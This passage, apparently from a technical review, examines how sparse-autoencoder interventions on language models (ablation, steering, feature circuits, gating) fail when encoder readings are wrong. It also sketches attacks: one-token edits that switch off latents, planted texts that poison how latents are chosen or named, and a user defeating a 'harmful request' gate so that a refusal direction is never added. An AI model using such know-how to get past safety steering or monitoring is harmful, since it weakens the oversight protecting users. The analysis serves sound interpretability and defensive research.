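A false zero in "The keys" is the most misleading of these errors because the experiment still produces an effect, but in the wrong direction. The experimenter might conclude that the latent suppresses plural verbs.

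### Projection removal

If $d_j$ has length 1, projection removal subtracts $(d_j \cdot h)\,d_j$. This expression doesn't use the encoder's reading, so a flip can't stop the removal from working. But the removal also deletes whatever other features contribute along $d_j$, which was 1.7 of the 2 units in the worked example with overlapping features.

Overlap can also make projection removal take away too little. In the three-colour example, when red and green are both at strength 1, projection removal subtracts only 0.5 units along the red direction, so half of the red remains but is offset by the green. Ablation with a correct reading would remove all of the red.

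On a text where the latent was falsely off, projection removal can show that something along $d_j$ mattered. Attributing the effect to one feature would also require showing that no other feature contributed much along that direction.

### Edits that replace the whole activation

So far the residual has stayed in place. Another common procedure encodes the activation, changes one latent, decodes the whole list, and puts the result back into the model instead of $h$. Researchers have used it in small models of formal grammars (*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024)), and in a speech recogniser that sometimes transcribes words nobody said (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026)). The edited activation is

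$$h_{new} = b_{dec} + c\,d_j + \sum_{i \neq j} z_i d_i$$

Without the residual, the edited activation no longer depends on the reading $z_j$, so clamping the latent to 3 gives exactly 3 units of it, whatever the encoder read. But the activation now depends on the readings of all the other latents, and the residual no longer corrects their errors. If the encoder misses "French" while someone clamps "refusal", the edit also removes "French", which an edit that kept the residual would have preserved.

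Ablation also gains less than the formula suggests. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares each edited run with a baseline that encodes and decodes without an edit, which sensibly keeps ordinary reconstruction error from counting as an effect of the latent. But if the latent is falsely zero, the feature is already missing from the baseline, except for whatever other latents restore. The ablated run is then identical to the baseline, so the measured effect is zero. Adding a fixed amount to the reading still works, and the result differs from the baseline by exactly that amount along $d_j$.

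How much harm the replacement does depends on the model. Jin and colleagues measured it without editing any latents. OpenVLA, another robot-control model, completed 68% of its simulated tasks. With its activations replaced by SAE reconstructions, it completed between 0% and 35%, depending on the layer:

| OpenVLA layer | Variance the SAE explained | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.1% | 0.0% |
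| 16 | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 24 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 31 | 99.5% | 34.8% |

The SAEs explained nearly all the variance at three of these layers, but the robot still failed. OpenVLA writes each movement as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 possible values. Jin and colleagues think small errors shift these tokens to neighbouring values, and that the mistakes build up as the robot moves. The same procedure hardly affected $\pi_{0.5}$, which produces continuous movements and completed at least 95% of its tasks at every layer tested.

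These errors came from ordinary inputs. It is hard to say how much error a one-token attack would add, because Li and colleagues' overlap scores don't measure reconstruction error, and a different set of latents can sometimes rebuild nearly the same vector. On attacked text, replacing the activation with its reconstruction is itself an intervention, since Saiyed and colleagues found that sparser reconstructions did more to stop attacks from transferring to the model. Anyone who edits latents this way on attacked inputs would need both the unedited reconstruction and the untouched model as baselines.

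### Attribution in feature circuits

A feature circuit shows which latents contributed to an output and how they influenced one another. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) presents such circuits for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. One example compares "The teacher" with "The teachers", using the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is" as the output measure $m$.

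Patching every latent separately would take too many runs, so they estimate the effects from slopes. In the simplest version, the attribution of latent $j$ is

$$(\nabla m \cdot d_j)\,(z_j^{patch} - z_j^{clean})$$

where the "clean" reading comes from the text under study and the "patch" reading from its partner. When a text has no partner, they estimate the effect of setting the reading to zero, which gives $-(\nabla m \cdot d_j)\,z_j$. This is the dose-times-slope formula again, and a misreading again affects only the dose. If a latent is falsely zero on a text without a partner, its attribution is zero, however steep the slope. The circuit keeps only latents whose attributions exceed a threshold, so the latent disappears from the map.

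The effect itself doesn't disappear, because Marks and colleagues include the residual as a node in the circuit. For an SAE at one point in the model, adding up the attributions of all the latents and the residual gives

$$\sum_i (\nabla m \cdot d_i)\,\Delta z_i + \nabla m \cdot \Delta r = \nabla m \cdot \Delta h$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the difference between the two texts. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the encoder. A misreading can therefore move credit from one latent to another, or from a latent with a name to a residual without one, but it can't change the total. A large residual node may mean that the dictionary lacks a feature, or that it has the feature and the encoder missed it. In these circuits the residuals mattered. They made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and leaving out the ones from the residual stream (the main vector that passes from layer to layer)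 severely disrupted the model.

In two parts of the method, the slope and the reading are not independent. In one, Marks and colleagues average the slope over ten points between the clean and patch readings to improve accuracy in early layers. A wrong reading changes where they measure the slope, so some of the error gets into the slope too.

The connections between latents are more vulnerable to encoder errors. The strength of a connection depends on how much the later latent's reading changes when the earlier latent's does, and calculating that change uses the later latent's encoder. Under ReLU, a latent that is off doesn't respond to small changes in its input. If the encoder wrongly reads a later latent as zero, every connection into it gets a strength of zero, even if all the earlier readings are right.

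Marks and colleagues average attributions over many examples, so an occasional flip would only weaken a latent's place in the circuit. A repair that uses the circuit on new texts does not have the protection of this averaging. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could learn gender instead of profession. They found 67 latents in its circuit and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its accuracy for gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

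The repaired classifier ablates those latents separately for each biography. If the encoder wrongly gives one of them a value of zero, that latent's contribution stays in, so a few well-chosen words might bring back some of the bias. The reported accuracies are for ordinary biographies, so they don't test this. Projection removal would avoid the problem but might delete information about profession that lies along the same directions.

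### Testing the prediction on flipped inputs

We can't work out from the algebra how often a flipped latent hides a feature that the model still uses. The obvious test is to flip a latent with a one-token edit and then intervene on the model as it processes the edited text. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test.

Suppose a "refusal" latent reads 2 on a harmful request, correctly, and ablating it there makes the model refuse less often. A one-token edit then takes the reading to 0. If the encoder misread, the 2 units are still there. If the activation really moved, they are gone. The table gives the amount along $d_j$ before and after each intervention on the edited text, with the behaviour we would expect if more of the direction means more refusals:

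| Intervention | Encoder misread | Activation moved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2; refuses as on the original | 0; refuses less |
| Latent ablation | 2 → 2; no change | 0 → 0; no change |
| Subtracting 2 units | 2 → 0; refuses less | 0 → −2; refuses still less, if it can |
| Projection removal | 2 → 0; refuses less | 0 → 0; no change |
| Patching in the original reading | 2 → 4; refuses more than on the original | 0 → 2; refuses as on the original |
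| Clamping to 3 | 2 → 5; refuses much more than on the original | 0 → 3; refuses somewhat more than on the original |
| Steering by 3 | 2 → 5; refuses much more than on the original | 0 → 3; refuses somewhat more than on the original |

Latent ablation can't show whether the feature has gone or is still there, because it does nothing in either case. Subtraction, patching, clamping and steering all change the activation, but each makes the same change in both cases. If the output responds linearly to that change, with the same slope, the size of the effect will also be the same. The experimenter therefore has to compare the final refusal rate with the rate on the original text. If patching in the original reading restores that rate, the feature had probably gone, but if it pushes refusals well above it, the feature was probably still there. A model that already refuses every time can't refuse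 more often, so a graded measure such as the log-probability of refusing would work better than a count.

Projection removal is the only one of these edits whose size depends on which explanation is right, but it removes everything along $d_j$, whichever feature it comes from. In the worked example, there may still be 2 units along $d_j$ that now come mostly from a different feature, in which case projection removal changes the activation even though refusal has faded. O'Neill and colleagues' slower search for the best readings could help. The experimenter would subtract only the amount that the search assigns to the "refusal" latent and see whether refusals fall.

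Some precautions would make the results easier to interpret. Since a model can hold the same information at several tokens, the experimenter should intervene wherever the latent was active on the original text. Subtracting an equal amount along other directions would show whether any disturbance of that size reduces refusals. Jin and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their robots, using edits of the same size along directions that didn't come from the SAE. Even with these controls, a model might keep refusing because of a second latent when the first has actually been removed, so it would help to start with latents whose ablation has a large effect on the original text.

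The test wouldn't take much work. Li and colleagues have released the code for their attack, the SAEs are public, and Guo and colleagues' method gets the slope with one backward pass per prompt. A good first case might be the Gemma 2 9B latent for words like "hurled", which turned off when "Mesozoic" replaced "several". The experimenter could project out the latent's decoder direction at "hurled" in both versions of the sentence and compare how much the model's predictions for the following words change.

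## How the encoder shapes the choice, name and dose of an intervention

Steering by a fixed amount doesn't use the encoder while the model runs. But encoder readings usually guide the earlier decisions about which of thousands of directions to use, what it stands for, and how far to push. A common procedure is to pick a latent that fires (has a nonzero reading) more often on refusals than on ordinary replies, name it after the texts on which it fires most strongly, and push by a multiple of its typical reading.

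An attacker who can slip texts into the collection that researchers use to choose and name latents could affect the choice, name and dose of an intervention. The mistake would carry over to every later run, including runs on untampered text. An attacker who controls only one prompt to a finished system can't affect these decisions, because they have already been made.

### Choosing latents by when they fire

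When an intervention is built from many texts, switching a latent on or off in a few of them hardly matters. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B to ask a particular kind of question about a topic, such as one about causes or evidence. For each of seven kinds, Morise collected 10,000–16,000 example questions, recorded how often each latent fired on them, and built a steering vector to move the model's firing rates towards those of the target kind. For four of the seven, a judge model's score for matching the intended kind peaked above 0.9 out of 1. If each question counts equally, switching a latent off on one question in 10,000 changes its firing rate by 0.01 percentage points.

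If the encoder consistently misses a feature when a question has a certain phrasing, collecting more questions with that phrasing gives the same wrong firing rate. Morise also uses the encoder's weights to predict how a push will change the firing rates, so such an error can enter the design of the intervention twice.

Smaller collections are easier to poison. For *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model and steering with them, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried choosing latents from 72 texts that expressed a concept and 72 that didn't. They gave each text the latent's highest reading at any token, then picked the latent with the best AUROC, which is the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher reading than a random text without it, counting ties as half. If a latent is on for all 72 texts with the concept and off for the rest, its AUROC is 1, and silencing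 it on one text with the concept lowers that to 0.993. If the runner-up scores 0.92, an attacker has to silence the better latent on 12 of the 72 texts, at every token of each, to get the runner-up chosen. Li and colleagues' attack changed readings at only one position per text, and nobody seems to have tried poisoning a selection set this way.

At the other extreme, He and colleagues shortlisted refusal latents from a single exchange, keeping those that fired on at least five tokens of the reply. Tampering with that exchange could therefore have removed the right latent from the list. But they then tried every latent on the shortlist and kept the one that steered best, so tampering would probably have left them with a weaker latent rather than one that does nothing.

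### Good detectors can be poor levers

Choosing latents by their readings assumes that a latent which detects a concept well will also steer towards it. AxBench is evidence against this. Wu and colleagues took concepts from Neuronpedia's names for latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 500 for each of two layers per model. For steering, a judge model rated each output 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean, so a zero on any of these makes the whole score zero. The averages were:

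| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent with the best AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means steers with the average activation on texts that have the concept minus the average on texts that don't. Picking latents by AUROC greatly improved detection but made steering very slightly worse. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as the best method in the table, but steering along its vector hardly worked. This fits the earlier point that the best vector for reading a feature can differ from the one that writes it. If better detection doesn't improve steering, an encoder that never flipped probably wouldn't have raised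 the SAE steering scores much either.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute part of the poor result to the choice of latents. They give each latent an input score for what makes it fire and an output score for what its direction does to the output. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the decoder direction would promote most if it were fed directly to the model's output layer. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are among these 20.

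For the output score, they run the model on the neutral phrase "In my experience," and add a large dose of the direction. They then find the best-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction for the next token. If it has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is the rise in $P$ over the unsteered run. Since the vocabulary is very large, the score for a token near the top is close to its probability.

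Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored high on both. One latent in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is about 0.000005, and steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it made the model write fluently about a girl's messy hair.

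To test the output score, they steered with each latent and counted how often its 20 tokens appeared in the text. The tokens appeared an average of 0.5–0.6 times per text across all latents, and 1.1–1.4 times for latents with output scores of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no gain. Late layers alone averaged about 0.8, so selecting late layers doesn't explain the whole gain. But the same 20 tokens define both the score and the measure of success, so some of the gain is unsurprising.

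Their rerun of AxBench on Gemma 2 9B is a more independent test, because the judge looks for the named concept instead of the 20 tokens:

| SAE steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement over Wu and colleagues' figures. Compared with their own unfiltered run, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and only 21% at layer 31. They suggest that the rest of the improvement may come from different sampled instructions or an unstable judge. The filter also drops a concept when its latent scores badly, instead of finding a better latent, so the filtered average covers an easier set of concepts than the figures for rival methods.

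Even so, choosing latents by output score protects well against flips. The encoder somewhat affects the score, because Arad and colleagues set the dose from the encoder's activations on the neutral phrase. But the experimenter picks that phrase, so an attacker who writes other texts can't change those activations.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that selecting the latents with the best activation statistics gives suboptimal steering across several tasks and steering methods. Latents whose directions closely resembled a probe's vector tended to steer about equally well. If a concept is split over several such latents, a flip that removes one from the selection may just replace it with another that works as well.

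### Attribution scores

Attribution is a more elaborate way to choose latents from their readings. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from SAE readings in GPT-2. It scored each latent's contribution with SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs. It then steered with 116 latents, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

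The size of a latent's SHAP score predicted the size of its effect only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. The sign of the score didn't significantly predict the direction of the effect (−0.05 and −0.16). In the neural network, SHAP and two other attribution methods agreed with one another (0.42–0.80) much better than with the measured effects. The evidence comes from one model, layer and task, and results from smaller random draws of 20 latents weren't significant after correction for multiple tests.

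There is a simple reason for the linear classifier's failure on direction. For a single review, the SHAP score of latent $j$ is

$$w_j\,(z_j - \bar{z}_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the classifier's weight and $\bar{z}_j$ is the latent's average reading on 100 background reviews. The researchers averaged this score over 2,000 other reviews from the same dataset. The average of $z_j$ over those reviews should differ from $\bar{z}_j$ only by chance, so the sign of the averaged score is mostly noise, even with a perfect encoder. The weights $w_j$ on their own predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

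In a second experiment, which is more relevant to flips, the researchers added a sentiment clause to neutral sentences, or deleted the sentiment word from others, and checked whether SHAP picked out the latents whose readings had changed. It did so well above chance for additions (AUROC 0.79) but not for deletions (0.52, where 0.5 is chance). They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents. The formula suggests another partial cause, since a latent with a reading of zero scores $-w_j\bar{z}_j$, which is small if the latent is usually off. A latent that the encoder wrongly switches off gets the same small score, so someone who ranks latents by their attributions on that text will probably overlook it.

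### Comparing the chosen latent with a random one

He and colleagues steered two Qwen3 models with their refusal latent, with a random latent, and not at all. These are the refusal rates on their mixed set of 805 harmless and 572 harmful requests:

| Model | Steering | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0.9% | 41.7% |
| | Random latent | 0.0% | 0.3% |
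| | Refusal latent | 10.6% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.8% | 76.0% |
| | Random latent | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| | Refusal latent | 28.5% | 93.0% |

Steering with the refusal latent clearly had an effect that an arbitrary push doesn't have, which supports an effect claim. Because the steering used a fixed vector, a flip on a test prompt could not have produced that effect.

The random latent is a strange control, though, because it almost eliminated refusals instead of leaving their rate unchanged. He and colleagues conclude that it disrupted the model indiscriminately. A model that writes nonsense won't produce any of the stock phrases that count as a refusal. The refusal latent had the same effect at high doses, with the refusal rate on harmful requests peaking at a steering coefficient of about 0.3–0.5 and then falling to nearly zero. The random latent's dose may therefore have been too high,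 especially if its decoder direction was longer than the refusal latent's, since the size of the intervention is the coefficient times that length.

The refusal latent had also been chosen over the rest of the shortlist, so a fairer comparison would be with the best of equally many random latents, each at its own best dose. We would learn more about the encoder's part in the choice by comparing it with the shortlisted latents that were not chosen, because those also fired on the refusal.

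### Naming latents from their top texts

A language model generates Neuronpedia's automatic names from the texts on which each latent fires. If the name is wrong, steering can change the output consistently and still fail AxBench, because the judge checks for the named concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the names tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract meanings, and that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor results.

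In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced these names with tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They used each latent as a detector for a tag, counting the tag as present if the latent fired on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches between latents and tags. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents performed nearly as well as LoRA on AxBench, though prompting was still better.

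Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which is some evidence against Arad and colleagues' view that activations do little to predict steering. Latents picked by matching tags steered better than random ones even under their original Neuronpedia names, so new names didn't account for all of the improvement. Some of the improvement may come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored better with these tags.

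Flipping whether a feature is active on one text is unlikely to change the feature's name under either naming scheme. In a 200-token post, flipping one token changes the share of active tokens by half a percentage point. If the name is based on 20 top texts, removing one still leaves 19 to base it on.

Planted texts threaten names more than they threaten choices based on firing rates. An attacker has to tamper with a sizeable share of the collection to shift a firing rate, but can take over a list of the 20 strongest texts by planting just 20, even among a million, if they all get higher readings than any natural text. It isn't clear whether a one-token edit can produce readings that high, because Li and colleagues scored only whether a latent was on or off. If it can, a "refusal" latent might be named "cooking". Its direction would still cause refusals, so only the identity claim would be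 false.

### Setting the dose

Wu and colleagues set the dose by multiplying a steering factor by the highest activation that Neuronpedia had recorded for the latent. That maximum comes from a single text, so one planted text could inflate it. Tuning the factor would undo most of the damage. Wu and colleagues tried 14 factors for each concept, chose the best on half of the test instructions, and scored it on the other half. If the recorded maximum were twice what it should be, the best factor would be half as large and the dose would be the same, as long as the 14 factors included one close to that value.

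The SHAP experiment was less protected against encoder errors. The researchers set an overall strength using three latents, then scaled it for each latent by that latent's average reading when active. If the encoder reads a latent at half its true strength, the intervention on that latent is half as strong as intended, and the latent will look less important than it is. Jørgensen and Hansen instead clamped each latent to fixed values from 100 to 575 and kept whichever worked best, so their doses didn't depend on typical readings.

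In Arad and colleagues' formula, the dose is a factor times the largest reading of any latent on the current prompt, so an attacker who controls only a single test input can still change it. With a factor of 2, a largest reading of 40 gives a push of 80. A token that lowers the largest reading to 25 cuts the push to 50, even if the latent being steered was never on. The formula also replaces the activation with the edited reconstruction, so errors in all the other readings affect the result too.

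### Steering behind a gate

Some methods consult the SAE on each input to decide whether to steer at all. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, steer CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with written labels. They multiply all of an image's active latents by a factor $\gamma$, decode the increase, and add $\lambda$ times the result to the activation. With $\alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$ and the reconstruction residual $r$, this gives

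$$h_{new} = h + \alpha\,(h - b_{dec}) - \alpha\,r$$

before they rescale the vector to its original length. The constant $b_{dec}$ is roughly the average activation, so the method pushes each image away from the average. The encoder matters only through $r$. If a flip replaces some latents with others that rebuild the same vector, the steering doesn't change at all.

Their gate measures the size of the residual relative to the image's distance from the average activation $\mu$:

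$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\lVert r\rVert^2}{\lVert h - \mu\rVert^2}$$

If this exceeds a threshold, they leave the image alone. They set the threshold from unlabelled training images, for example at the 90th percentile of the errors. Then they took an SAE trained on three image collections, including CIFAR-100, and applied it to six others. These are the accuracies with the 90th-percentile gate:

| Images | No steering | Always steering | With the gate | Share steered |
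|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07% | 64.63% | 64.27% | 99.93% |
| Aircraft | 24.87% | 18.57% | 24.87% | 0.00% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.79% | 45.78% | 51.80% | 0.11% |
| Food101 | 80.72% | 81.06% | 80.72% | 0.00% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.61% | 30.76% | 30.39% | 54.20% |

The gate prevented large losses on aircraft and scenes but gave up a small gain on food. It left steering on for more than half of the satellite images, and accuracy on that set was lower than with no steering or constant steering. Good reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee that steering will help. However, small differences between the rows may not mean much. On the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, the loosest gate steered all but 0.66% of the images and scored 1.09 points below constant steering, a larger gap than the unsteered images could explain.

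Reconstruction error suits this method because the method amplifies every active latent equally. The same error would be a poor safeguard for an intervention on one latent. If 100 latents each contribute one unit at right angles to one another, missing one raises the FVU by only 0.01, while the average FVU on CIFAR-100 was already about 0.21. The gate would still allow the intervention, but ablating the missed latent would do nothing.

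A gate can also depend on a single latent. For example, a company might add a "refusal" direction only when a "harmful request" latent is on. A user who finds a word that switches the latent off would then prevent the system from adding the direction, even though the direction itself would work as well as before.

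## Latents that miss a feature but can still steer it

The encoder can miss a feature even when nobody has tampered with the input, and the latent's decoder direction may still steer it. The clearest demonstration is *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 preprint by Mohamed Abdessalem Bal, an independent researcher. Bal trained SAEs on a small artificial model whose features were known in advance, then tested separately whether latents detected each feature and whether their decoder directions could steer it.

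### An audit with known features

The model compresses 32 features into an activation vector with 8 entries and is trained to reconstruct them from it. On any input, each feature is absent with probability 0.95 and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training penalized errors on some features more than others, and the model represented the 22 with the largest penalties and dropped the other 10.

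Bal audited two TopK SAEs with 128 decoder directions each. The good one keeps 4 latents per input. The other keeps 13, which is far too many when only about one of the 22 features is present on an average input, and Bal included it as a deliberately degraded case. The audit had four steps:

1. For each feature, find the decoder direction with the largest cosine similarity, ignoring the sign. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 the opposite direction.) The feature counts as recovered if the cosine is at least 0.90 in size.
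2. Present the feature on its own 500 times and record how often the matched latent fires.
3. On inputs like these, set the latent to zero. The drop in the feature's output, divided by the average change in the other features' outputs, is the ablation specificity.
4. On inputs without the feature, set the latent to a fixed value, which is negative if the match points the opposite way. The rise in the feature's output, divided in the same way, is the steering specificity.

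These are the results of a re-run with fixed random seeds:

| | Good SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered, out of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered features whose latent never fired | 2 | 3 |
| Size of the cosine for those features | 0.9997, 0.9998 | 0.986, 0.994, 0.9995 |
| Median ablation specificity | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| Median steering specificity | 37.7 | 16.9 |

The medians also include a few recovered features from outside the 22.

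For the five features whose latents never fired, ablating the latents had no effect, but steering with them raised the features with specificities of 143–310, far above the medians. A latent can therefore fail completely to detect a feature and still steer it. The audit used ordinary inputs, so it doesn't test what happens to a latent under attack.

### Two features on one line

All five cases involve what Bal calls an antipodal pair, two features whose directions are almost exactly opposite. If the two features rarely occur together, a model can store both on one line, with positive values for one and negative values for the other.

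Features 1 and 8 point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.9998. Latent 78 of the good SAE points along feature 1. When feature 1 is present, the latent's raw score is positive, and it fired every time, with an ablation specificity of 535. When feature 8 is present, the raw score is negative and the encoder sets it to zero, so the latent never fired. But subtracting the latent's decoder direction still steers the activation towards feature 8, with a specificity of 310. Both figures are probably so high because other features have little component along the line these two share, so moving the activation along it hardly affects them.

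Steering with the wrong sign can hide this. Bal's first steering code always pushed in the positive direction. In a test where the match pointed the opposite way, the measured effect was exactly zero because the model's output can't go below zero, so a working direction looked useless.

Bal counts five antipodal pairs, but two of them repeat features already counted in the other SAE, so the evidence covers three distinct pairs in one artificial model.

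### Was there a second latent?

The audit doesn't establish Bal's conclusion that the SAE learned one latent for each shared line and that better training can't remove the problem. Readings can't be negative, so latent 78 can't help rebuild feature 8. If the SAE rebuilds feature 8 at all, it has to use other latents, and one of them may point the opposite way from latent 78. The matching step would miss that latent because it ignores the sign of the cosine and keeps only the largest, choosing a silent latent at −0.9997 over a working one at +0.9995.

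Bal doesn't report which latents fire on feature 8. In the good SAE, neither feature in the third pair had a silent match, so a shared line doesn't always lead to a silent match.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a second latent. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives the best dictionary for data that lie on a single line. If the data sit at their lowest value more than half the time, one latent is enough. Otherwise the best dictionary has two, pointing in opposite directions. On the line that features 1 and 8 share, the lowest values occur only when feature 8 is present, which is rare, so the best dictionary should have two latents. The derivation assumes a penalty on the size of the readings instead of TopK, and an encoder that always finds the best code, so it may not describe Bal's SAEs exactly.

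In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. Most of those that fire on over 30% of tokens have a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors. Ablating one latent of the pair does nothing on texts where only its partner is active, even though the model may be using the same line in activation space there. Removing the projection onto that line would cover both latents.

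Sun and colleagues also steered Gemma 2 2B in both directions along these lines. A judge model decided whether each continuation was closer to the prompt passages where one latent had fired or to those where its partner had. For several pairs in the middle layers, steering reliably moved the text to the intended side. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one prompt, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the judge saw example passages from other texts instead, the share of unclear verdicts for the best pairs rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. These results support the effect claim well, but an identity claim would need a name for each direction that fits every text, and such names may not exist.

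### The 77% figure

The abstract of Bal's preprint reports that in a degraded SAE, the latents of up to 77% of recovered features never fire, a much higher share than 3 in 18. That figure comes from an earlier run, in which the matched latents of 17 of the 22 features never fired. But those 17 include matches below the 0.90 cosine threshold for recovery, and the preprint identifies only one above it, at 0.92. With these settings, the SAE recovered only 11% of the 22 features on average, or two or three, so most of the 17 can't have been recovered.

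Most of the failures in that run also had a different cause. TopK kept other latents instead because they had higher scores. One latent in the re-run was so close to the cutoff that rounding differences between the Linux and Windows versions of the software changed the outcome. The degraded SAE had 18 recovered features and 3 silent latents on Linux, and 19 and 4 on Windows. A latent this close to the cutoff can switch off even when the input doesn't change.

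The degraded SAE went from recovering two or three features to recovering 18 under nominally the same settings, so we can infer little about any other SAE from the exact rates. The re-run used one seed per SAE and tested features one at a time. Among latents that fired, cosine correlated less strongly with the logarithm of ablation specificity in the degraded SAE (0.47) than in the good SAE (0.86).

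Bal then tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts such as beekeeping and cartography. GPT-2's true feature directions are unknown, so Bal estimated each one by difference in means, from eight prompts about the concept and eight others, and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts met it, and one of their latents never fired on its eight prompts. One latent in seven, tested on so few prompts, is weak evidence. Bal doesn't report whether this latent could still steer its concept. The typical specificities were only 1.6 for ablation and 2.2 for steering, so even the latents that fired had little effect specific to their concepts.

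Bal recommends testing a latent for its intended use, with a reading test for monitoring and a steering test for steering. Checking whether a latent fires takes a single pass through the encoder and would have flagged all five silent latents before any intervention.

### Feature absorption

In language models, a latent can also miss a feature because a more specific latent fires in its place. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words. In an SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", fires on that token instead.

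Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on the word "short", latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from latent 1085's decoder direction, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect.

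The model therefore did rely on "starts with S" for this word, although ablating latent 6510 would have suggested that it didn't. Chanin and colleagues didn't steer with latent 6510 on "short", but adding its decoder direction would presumably still push the model towards S.

### Why training leads to absorption

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case. Let $w_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w_2$ the direction for "short". They are at right angles and have length 1, each feature has strength 1 when present, and the second never occurs without the first. Now consider two latents with these encoder and decoder vectors, where $a$ is a number between 0 and 1:

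$$e_1 = w_1 - a\,w_2, \qquad e_2 = w_2$$

$$d_1 = w_1, \qquad d_2 = w_2 + a\,w_1$$

With $a = 0$ each latent has its own feature. When both features are present, the readings are $1 - a$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1 - a)\,w_1 + (w_2 + a\,w_1) = w_1 + w_2$$

This is exact for every $a$, but the readings add up to $2 - a$. A training penalty on their sum therefore favours $a = 1$, where the first latent reads zero on every "short".

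Suppose $a = 1$ and the word is "short". The interventions then do the following:

- Ablating latent 1 does nothing, so the model seems not to use "starts with S".
- Ablating latent 2 removes both features, so "short" gets the credit for both.
- Steering along $d_1$ adds "starts with S" and nothing else.
- Clamping latent 1 to 1 raises "starts with S" from 1 to 2.
- Projection removal along $d_1$ removes exactly "starts with S".

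Latent 1 misses its feature but can still steer it. This also happened in Bal's audit, but here no two features point in opposite directions. Latent 2 has the further problem that its decoder direction mixes two features.

Absorption can also be partial. In one of Chanin and colleagues' artificial examples, the general feature varied slightly in strength. When the specific feature was also present, the general latent activated at 0.22 for a true strength of 1, 0.12 for 0.9, and zero for 0.75. Ablating the general latent would then remove only part of the feature.

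A better encoder wouldn't fix this. With the two decoder directions above and $a = 1$, readings of 0 for latent 1 and 1 for latent 2 rebuild the activation exactly. Because this code uses only one latent, O'Neill and colleagues' slower search for the best sparse code would also leave latent 1 at zero, even though the word has the feature. The search is therefore of limited help in deciding whether a feature is still present after a flip.

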